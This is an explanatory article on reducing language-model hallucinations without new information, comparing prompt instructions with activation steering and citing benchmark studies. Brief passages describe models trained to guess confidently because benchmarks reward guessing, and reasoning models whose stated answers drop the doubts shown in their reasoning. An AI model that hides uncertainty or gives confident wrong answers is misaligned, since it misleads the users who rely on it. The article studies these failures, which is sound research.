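# Reducing hallucinations in language models: editing internal features compared with prompting

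## What is a hallucination, and which ones can be fixed without new information?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model's answers to questions read fluently and are often right. A hallucination is an answer that is wrong but shows no sign of doubt. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong birth date, or a quotation credited to the wrong author, when the model presents it as fact.

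Developers can reduce hallucinations by training the model further or connecting it to a search engine. They can also reword the prompt or change its instructions without adding facts, or edit the numbers that the model computes while reading it. These last two methods are less expensive and leave the weights unchanged, but they can't supply a date that the model never learned. How much they can help depends on how many wrong answers come from missing knowledge, and how many from knowledge that is stored in the weights but not used in the answer.

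### From the prompt to the next word

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer computes a correction from the list in front of it and from the lists belonging to earlier tokens, and adds the correction on:

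h′ = h + f(h, earlier tokens)

Here h is an activation, the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. Two settings commonly adjust sampling. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, and top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. No step in this loop checks the text against a record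 of facts, so the model produces a wrong date by the same computation as a right one.

Someone who wants a better answer without retraining the model can therefore change the prompt before the computation starts or edit the activations while it runs. Anyone who can type a prompt can rewrite it, but editing activations requires access to the running model, which outsiders have for open models and seldom for commercial ones. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a change at one layer can alter attention in later layers, the residual stream and eventually the choice of word. Of the 116 works in Huang's review, 48 deal mainly with internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, although Huang attributes this concentration to the review's emphasis on steering. Most of the others cover methods that add evidence to the input, adjust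 token probabilities, revise a finished draft or control when the model answers at all.

### Wrong about the world, or untrue to a document

In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds it today. If the model copies the name from the passage, its answer is faithful to the passage but false, whereas the current holder's name would be true but unsupported by the passage. The copied name would have been correct if the user had asked who held the office according to the passage.

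The two failures call for different tests, and a low score on one does not predict the score on the other. To measure faithfulness, the company Vectara has models summarise short news articles and counts how many summaries contain information absent from the article. It also tracks how often a model declines to summarise. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported rates from about 0.8% to 4.9% in August 2025, for models that developers have since replaced. To measure factual error, researchers mostly use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers a question without a document and a grader checks the response against a known answer.

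Making a model more faithful to a source can make factual errors more likely. Context-aware decoding computes the next-token probabilities with and without a supplied passage, and favours the tokens that the passage makes more likely. Huang observes that if the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that depends most on the passage. Favouring it would then make the output more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

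An intervention can reduce hallucinations by correcting false answers or by withholding them. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, one intervention might change the answer to "Canberra" and another might change it to "I don't know". The second removes the false answer but doesn't give the user the right one. It may also withhold answers that were right, which lowers the model's coverage, the share of questions it answers.

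### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to how developers train and score models. They begin with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has little to go on if the date appeared once or never in its training text. Under their assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text, even if every sentence in that text is true.

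So much for why the model lacks the answer. For its habit of giving one anyway, Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing never loses. Developers who tune a model to climb such rankings are tuning it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns

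p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the chance of being right is better than 90%. The arithmetic is hard to dispute for benchmarks that score this way. How much of a given model's error rate it accounts for is an empirical matter, which the argument leaves open.

Recent models still err often on prompts that developers pick for their difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that, on the company's internal benchmark of error-inducing prompts, the model erred on 16.7% at its low reasoning setting, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. At the maximum setting, which lets the model work longer before it answers, the rate was 4.3%, compared with about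 22% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversation. Still, the same model made about three-quarters fewer errors at the setting that used more computation. This would count as repair without new information only if the model had no search tool during the test.

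### Asking the same question again

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test for whether a model lacks a fact or has it but fails to produce it. They ask the same question again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, and check whether the model ever gives the right answer. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

If any variant yields the right answer, Kim and colleagues treat the knowledge as accessible and call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If no variant yields the right answer and every response is confident, they call the error a confabulation, the clinical word for a false account that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive.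 If no variant yields the right answer but at least one response admits doubt, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as hallucination.

Few researchers have made these distinctions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one wanted hallucination to be distinguished from uncertainty, though only four said their own work had done so. About 15% of the reviewed papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of these had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would remove the error.

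Kim and colleagues put trivia questions from TriviaQA and short factual questions from SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked each question in 450 ways by combining 30 paraphrases, five decoding settings and three instructions that demand a bare answer, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." The decoding settings were greedy decoding and the four combinations of temperature 0.2 or 0.7 with top-p 0.80 or 0.95. A second version of the labelling adds a fourth instruction, which invites the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

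If a paraphrase hinted at the answer, the "recovered" knowledge would really be new information. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the paraphrase with its log-probability given the original question. The difference centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. Labels based on about ten paraphrases match those from the full pool with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Across decoding settings, the labels agreed in 85% of comparisons, even though Llama's responses were identical in only 34%.

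An error's label depends on which paraphrases were tried. Trying more can only change confabulations into semantic illusions, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation share as an upper limit on the knowledge that is out of reach. But the share of semantic illusions may overstate what rewording can fix, because one correct response is enough for an error to count as one. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases succeeded with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Some of those successes may be luck when a question has few plausible answers. Even when they are not, a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which wording produced the right one.

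### What permission to say "I don't know" changes

The table gives the results for both versions of the labelling. The shares come from ten paraphrases per question and cover only questions the model first got wrong. The correction rates are averages over methods that estimate the model's uncertainty and use it to flag or revise answers.

| Label (Kim and colleagues) | Share, answer-only instructions | Share, "I don't know" instruction added | Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | Detected errors corrected, labels with "I don't know" added |
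|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.0% | 0.4% |

A question moves from the confabulation row to the uncertainty row if the model expresses doubt under any one condition and gives the right answer under none. With ten paraphrases, adding an instruction that permits doubt creates at least ten more chances for this to happen. A model could answer "I don't know" to one paraphrase and state the same falsehood for the other nine, and the question would still leave the confabulation row. The fall from 0.36 to 0.04 therefore doesn't show that the instruction turns nine in ten confabulations into honest abstentions.

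The shift shows only that, for most of the questions that had looked like solid confabulations, some way of asking brings out doubt. A separate measurement is needed to find how many wrong answers, and how many right ones, a single abstention prompt would turn into abstentions.

The remaining 4% are the worst cases because the model asserts a falsehood under every wording, even when the instruction gives it the option not to. The uncertainty-based detection methods missed 50.4% of these, compared with about 36% of semantic illusions. They gave their highest average suspicion scores to expressed uncertainty, the questions on which the model already tended to admit doubt. A detector can therefore get a good aggregate score by catching mostly those questions.

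### Which errors the existing methods repair

Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. Each method received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and between 2% and 4% of the confabulations. For confabulations, the spread across methods was larger than the average, which means that a minority of methods produced most of the few successes.

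These percentages slightly overstate the methods' success because they leave out errors the methods never flagged. The correcting methods in this group missed about 28% of semantic illusions, so they repaired roughly a fifth of the total. By the re-asking test, more than three in five of the two models' wrong answers were recoverable without new information, and the methods recovered a modest part of them.

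Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. This is low for the only approach that could in principle supply a missing fact, and like the others, these methods corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations. Kim and colleagues infer that success depends on whether the added material contains the particular fact the model lacks. They also found that the methods used outside knowledge at similar rates for all three kinds of error, including errors that rewording might have fixed with less effort.

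A sceptic could call the contrast circular, since prompt-level methods will naturally fail on confabulations if these are defined as errors that no prompt corrects. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the variants used to assign the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no paraphrasing, including some that work on decoding or internal states. This answers the charge of strict circularity, but part of the gap could still have a simpler explanation, which is that semantic illusions are near misses. If a model already answers a question correctly one time in six, any method needs to make only a small difference to correct it. Under either explanation, it makes sense to try several phrasings of a question before adding retrieval.

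The results give some reason to look inside the model for the harder errors. Kim and colleagues grouped the uncertainty-based methods by where they read their signal. Those that relied on the model's own words were the worst at detecting confabulations, as one would expect, since these errors contain no verbal hint of doubt. Those that read internal states were the best at detecting confabulations and also corrected the most, though they still corrected few.

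Two of the 14 methods use internal states while the model is still forming its answer. NoVo measures the size of the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and ActLCD contrasts the predictions of different layers. Together they corrected a small number of confabulations, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such methods may reach knowledge that no prompt can. They also offer a more ordinary explanation for NoVo, which is that it ranks a list of candidate answers that may already contain the right one. Both methods use internal signals to choose between outputs without changing the activations, so their results provide little evidence about what a direct edit could recover.

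## What can a prompt do about wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues asked a model the same question hundreds of times to find out whether it could answer, but most people write a single instruction and attach it to every question. Some instructions encourage the model to abstain when it would probably be wrong. Others try to improve the answer by asking the model to reason before replying or to check its own draft.

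### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest instruction is something like "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." It might work because training and benchmarks favour guessing, and the instruction makes a non-answer acceptable. It does not specify how unsure the model should be before it says "I don't know".

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on PopQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they required it to guess, which showed whether it had held back a right answer or a wrong one. They also tested a longer prompt of their own, also called I-CALM. It asks for a confidence score with each answer, sets a payoff of one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

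The table converts their coverage and error rates into counts per 100 questions. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to abstain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Permission to abstain | 48 | 23 | 30 |
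| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

When a sentence in the prompt allowed the models to abstain, GPT-5 mini gave far fewer wrong answers, but it also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. The sentence was useful with Gemini, which withheld only 16% of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones. The same sentence made Llama abstain on 99.8% of the questions, which left it useless.

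I-CALM prevented this collapse in Llama and made almost no difference to Gemini's totals. GPT-5 mini answered about 27 more questions per 100 with I-CALM than with permission alone, and roughly half of the extra answers were wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the two prompts score about the same. Zong and colleagues prefer I-CALM because it makes the model better at abstaining on the questions it would get wrong. They measure this by taking the share of errors the model withheld and subtracting the share of right answers it withheld. For GPT-5 mini, the result is 0.44 with I-CALM and 0.35 with permission alone.

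When Zong and colleagues also counted the forced guesses, the overall error rate varied only modestly between versions of their prompt. The prompts mainly changed which answers the user saw and did little to make the model's best guess more accurate.

Permission to abstain seems to work better when the question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, describing when the model should not give a definite answer. Models abstained more often when they should have, and precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, did not fall significantly.

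One plausible reason for the better result is that anyone can see from the question that the dog's weight is missing, but can't tell from a question about an obscure author's birthplace whether the model ever learned it. The precision figure is also a weak guarantee for someone who mostly asks answerable questions, because in a test with many unanswerable questions, precision can stay high while the model declines more of the answerable ones.

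### Warnings about false details

A related instruction warns the model that the user's text may contain mistakes. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test. Without a warning, the models routinely explained the invented item as if it were real. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors "nearly in half". Medical Economics (2025) reported error rates between 50% and 82.7% for the six models without the caution. With the caution, GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%.

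This is a large effect for a one-line warning. But because every case contained a fabrication, a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have got a perfect score. Measuring the warning's downside would require also including rare conditions that do exist and counting how often the model rejected them when given the warning.

### Stating how sure the model must be

Permission to abstain lets the model decide how certain it must be before answering. Kalai and colleagues proposed a stated threshold, which is meant to set that level. A later version of their wording reads, for a threshold of 75%, "[Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct.]" A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. Answering and abstaining therefore have the same expected score when the chance of being correct is 75%, as they would if each error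 lost three points and abstaining earned none.

To follow this rule, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare the estimate with the threshold, so it should abstain more as the threshold rises. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 500 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The main test used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion weights. On average, abstention fell slightly instead of rising, from 24% of the questions at a threshold of 50% to 20% at 75% and 19% at 90%.

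Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At the 75% threshold, average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. But changing the threshold still made almost no difference, with abstention at 93%, 91% and 92% for the three levels. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily have taken the increase as evidence that the models were following the rule.

The extra line reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones. When Moon told the checkpoints never to abstain, they got an average of about 47 out of 100 questions right and 53 wrong. With the line and the 75% threshold, they answered only 9% of the questions, and 84% of those answers were right. That left fewer than eight right answers and between one and two wrong ones per 100 questions. Under the stated scoring rule, this average result was less than 0.01 points per question better than never answering.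 Without the line, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than never answering.

Under the rule, a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, but in one checkpoint the decisions on up to 40% of questions broke this pattern. The average was 13.5%. Moon acknowledges that stating a different threshold might itself change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and that noise could add some reversals.

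Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points.

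The most capable models respond more to the threshold. In a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, cited by Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini barely responded to the size of the penalty. When they raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, using their prompt without the five principles, the error rate among the model's answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but the share of right answers that the model still gave fell from 90% to 68%.

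Ordinary software can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. The prompt with the "I abstain" line had let through 7%, of which 82% were right. How well the method works depends on the questions used for the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it did worse than never answering.

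### Worked examples

A few-shot prompt places several solved questions before the real one. A language model continues the pattern of the text it is given, so the examples can set the length and format of the reply and show what an abstention looks like. A prompt in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) includes one example question with an ordinary answer and another with the answer "I don't know."

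The choice of examples in a prompt limits what the model can learn from them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines a stated threshold with two examples. One asks for the capital of France and gives the answer "Paris". The other asks which integer an unspecified person privately chose yesterday and gives the answer "IDK". Nearly every model has learned the capital of France, and nobody could know the integer. The examples therefore show how to abstain but give little guidance on questions that the model might or might not be able to answer.

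Moon tried to mark this boundary with eight examples for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Each showed the model answering or declining according to the estimated chance that its own answer was right. At a threshold of 75%, Moon compared these examples with two other prompts, the "I abstain" line and an instruction to state a probability before deciding. The best of the three scored almost the same as a retrained version of the model, which answered about 1% of the questions and did not detectably outperform never answering. The examples could therefore have helped only a little, at least in this model. They also take work to prepare, since examples that mark one model's boundary may be wrong for another.

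### Reasoning before answering

The usual request is something like "Think through the question step by step before you answer." The model reads its own output as it writes, so an intermediate result can help it find the next one. If it is asked where a novel's author was born, it can first write the author's name and then try to recall the birthplace. If it never learned the birthplace, the extra step doesn't help.

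*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concluded from its experiments that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces hallucination, though not in every case. The more detailed evidence comes from models trained to reason at length, a stronger intervention than a request in the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining when they should.

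The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects in which these models are strongest. When a problem was missing a quantity, they often made one up and solved the problem anyway. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on solvable problems. On problems with missing information, it abstained no more often with the higher limit in one dataset and less often in another. The reasoning text frequently included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but still fail to abstain when it can't.

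These models date from early 2025, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Terra show the opposite pattern, with far fewer errors when the model reasoned for longer. Both results could hold if reasoning helps a model find answers that exist but also makes it less likely to stop without one. A user who asks for reasoning may therefore also need to ask the model to check whether the question can be answered.

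### Drafting, checking and revising

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) describes a method that splits one request into several. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them, and revises the draft. The instruction for the second step could be "List the facts in this draft and write a question to check each one."

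Suppose a user asks which of Verdi's operas come from Shakespeare, and the draft lists *Macbeth*, *Otello*, *Falstaff* and *Rigoletto*. One check question could be "What is *Rigoletto* based on?" If the model answers that it is based on a play by Victor Hugo, it can remove the opera from the list. It helps to ask this in a separate prompt, because a model that can still see the draft may repeat the mistake. The method suits errors where the model has the fact but the original question did not bring it out.

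Dhuliawala and colleagues reported fewer hallucinations in 2023, with models that developers have long since replaced. Later work has focused on a basic weakness, that the model checks its draft with the same weights that produced it. If the model learned that *Rigoletto* comes from Shakespeare, it will probably give the same wrong answer to the check question and leave the title in its answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where answers depend on detailed and changing information, and combines the method with search. Huang makes the same point about repeated sampling, because repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence.

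Moon's fresh-chat question, "Is the proposed answer correct?", is a simple self-check. When Moon used the models' ratings without correction and kept only answers rated above 75%, the average score was 0.65, below the 0.75 for never answering, because the models rated their own answers too highly. With OLMo 3 7B, the method was still slightly worse than never answering after the ratings were corrected against 100 questions with known answers, and slightly better with 200. The self-check therefore gave some information about which answers were wrong, but using it required known answers to work out how far to discount the ratings.

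The full Chain-of-Verification method, which this test did not cover, uses narrower questions and can correct an answer instead of withholding it. The wider evidence is hard to compare. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, reports that hallucinations fell by 20–35% with methods in which a model reviews its own output and by 30–50% with methods that retrieve documents. These figures come from varied medical applications, so the difference only suggests that retrieval works better. A reduction in hallucinations also doesn't show how many right answers, if any, the model changed to wrong ones during the review.

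### The same request in different words

Instructions with nearly the same meaning can have very different effects. The table below gives the average abstention of Moon's 12 checkpoints on the same 500 questions with each addition to the prompt. All of the rules use a 75% threshold.

| Added to the question | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Original rule, with "Keep your reply to a few words." | 9% |
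| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure that your answer is correct." | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule expressed as a three-point penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| Rule telling the model to reply "I don't know" below 75% | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule, with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." | 91% |

The models also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With the original rule, the final version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 70% of questions, while the final version of Tulu 3 8B abstained on 4%.

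A prompt that works on one model may need rewriting for another. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a given threshold. The prompt they had used with GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, and used the one that produced 100% abstention. This search finds wording that makes the model abstain at the extreme threshold, but it doesn't test whether the model withholds right or wrong answers at ordinary thresholds.

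Instructions can also interfere with each other. A request for brevity roughly halved abstention under the original rule, even though brevity has nothing to do with certainty. The effect was far larger in the version of OLMo 3 that Moon had retrained to abstain. At the 75% threshold, that model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. A developer's system prompt often contains dozens of instructions about tone, length and format, and any of them could have a similar side effect.

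Huang reviews experiments in which moving a relevant passage within a long prompt changed the model's performance. Those experiments moved evidence, but an instruction to abstain is also text that the model must pick up from its context, so it could plausibly lose influence in the same way. The safest course is to test the instruction in prompts as long and crowded as the ones people will use.

### When the prompt contains the facts

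Search results in a prompt can correct errors that no instruction would, because they can supply a fact the model is missing. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that used outside knowledge corrected more confabulations than the others did.

Search can also fail, because the system has to find a relevant passage and decide whether to trust it, and the model then has to use it. Huang suggests testing these steps separately by giving the model a passage known to be correct, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving the passage around within the prompt. If the model still answers wrongly with the correct passage in the prompt, better search will not help.

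Counting sources is an unreliable way to decide what to trust, because several search results may be copies of one article. Labelling where each passage came from helps only a little. In one system that Huang reviews, labels that distinguished retrieved passages from text the model had written raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

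Editing a model's activations adds no facts about the question, so a prompt that includes search results containing the answer has an advantage unrelated to how well prompting works. A fair comparison between prompting and internal edits gives both methods the same information, either by leaving out the search results or by also supplying them to the edited model.

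## How is a model steered by adding a direction to its activations?

In activation steering, a researcher looks for a direction that separates the activations of truthful answers from those of false ones. A program then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, and can turn the edit off for the next question.

### From examples to an edit

The usual procedure has six steps:

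1. Collect contrasting examples. For truthfulness, these could be questions followed by a true or a false answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra" and "What is the capital of Australia? Sydney".
2. Run the model on each example and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. Compute the direction. The simplest way is to subtract the average activation of the false examples from that of the true ones. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two groups apart, and use its weights as the direction.
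4. Choose which layer and which tokens to edit.
5. Choose the strength by trying several values on questions that played no part in computing the direction.
6. Run the edited model on a further set of questions and measure the result.

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method from 2024, takes the difference between the two averages and adds it to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. A program can also remove the direction:

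h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v is the sum of the products of the matching entries of h and v. If v has length 1, h·v is the component of h along v, and subtracting (h·v)v from h removes that component. Researchers remove a direction to suppress a behaviour, or to test whether the behaviour depends on that direction.

An invented activation with two entries shows both edits. Suppose the truthful examples average (1.0, 2.0) and the false ones average (0.2, 1.4). The difference is (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1, so v = (0.8, 0.6). A new question produces h = (0.5, 1.0), whose component along v is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.0. Adding v with α = 0.5 gives (0.9, 1.3) and raises the component to 1.5, halfway between the false average's component of 1.0 and the truthful average's 2.0. Removing v from the original h gives (−0.3, 0.4), whose component is zero. Removal therefore moves the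 activation past the false average, to a value that may be unusual for either group.

The right strength, α, differs between models, partly because their activations differ in size, so a value that works for one model is a poor guide to the value for another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scaled the added direction by the length of each activation, but still used a tenth of the relative strength for Gemma 3 12B that they used for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

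### Inference-Time Intervention

Researchers usually compare new ways of steering models towards truthfulness with the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The paper edited LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. Each question comes with several true and false answers, giving 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

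Li and colleagues edited only the outputs of some of the model's 1,024 attention heads, not the whole residual stream. They recorded each head's output at the last token of every question-answer pair and trained one probe per head on four-fifths of the data to tell true answers from false ones. On the remaining fifth, many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the model has information its answers do not reflect. Part of the gap may arise because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one.

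They then ranked the heads by the accuracy of their probes and edited only the top 48. For each of these heads, the program adds

α × σ × θ

to the output, where θ is the head's direction and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. The factor σ makes the push larger in heads whose outputs normally vary more. The program repeats the edit for every token the model predicts.

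The table compares several directions, each at its best strength. "True and informative" multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Direction (LLaMA-7B) | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
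| No edit | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 | 2.19 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 2.21 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 45.1 | 2.41 |

About 97% of answers were informative without the edit and 94% with the difference of means, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers. Evasive answers therefore don't account for most of the gain at this strength. As Li and colleagues raised α further, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually fell. The edit also made the model worse at predicting text outside the benchmark. If cross-entropy is in the usual natural-log units, an increase of 0.25 means that the model gave the actual next token about 22% less probability on (geometric) average.

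Steering raised the combined score more in models already trained to follow instructions, but it also had larger side effects. The score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 for Vicuna, both built on LLaMA. Vicuna's cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, and the share of its answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%.

The choice of heads to edit also mattered. When Li and colleagues edited all the heads in LLaMA-7B, the best combined score was 35.4. They also compared the edit with putting worked examples in the prompt, allowing each method to use 5% of the questions. The model scored 49.5 with the examples, 43.5 with the edit, and 51.4 with both.

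In each layer, the edit adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations. A developer can therefore store it permanently in the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer already adds, with almost no extra computation. But the edit is also the same for every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without it.

### Which activations to record

Li and colleagues computed their directions from activations recorded after the model had read a complete answer. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, asked whether that is the right moment to record them. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the form of the edit fixed and varied only the text and tokens used to build the direction.

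In their initial comparison, Ye and colleagues got the best results from a prompt that requests the behaviour, recording the activation at its last token, before any answer. Directions from this source produced the behaviour in 47.6% of cases on average. The rate was 19.8% when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that displays the behaviour, and 24.8% when they used the prompt and answer together and recorded the last token, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations work best when recorded as the model is about to produce the behaviour, and less well when recorded from text in which the behaviour has already appeared.

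An activation at the end of a prompt also reflects the question's topic and the format of the chat. To remove these influences, Ye and colleagues ran the final part of each prompt again without the request or the demonstrations, and subtracted the second activation from the first. For directions based on averages, this raised the success rate in Gemma to 86.3%, from 60.1% with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. The other two models also improved.

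All of these rates are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. The tasks involved mentioning a subject, adopting a style, refusing, and giving wrong or nonsensical answers. Ye and colleagues did not test whether steering could help a model answer more questions correctly, though the advantage of recording before the answer may well extend to truthfulness.

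### Separate goals and separate inputs

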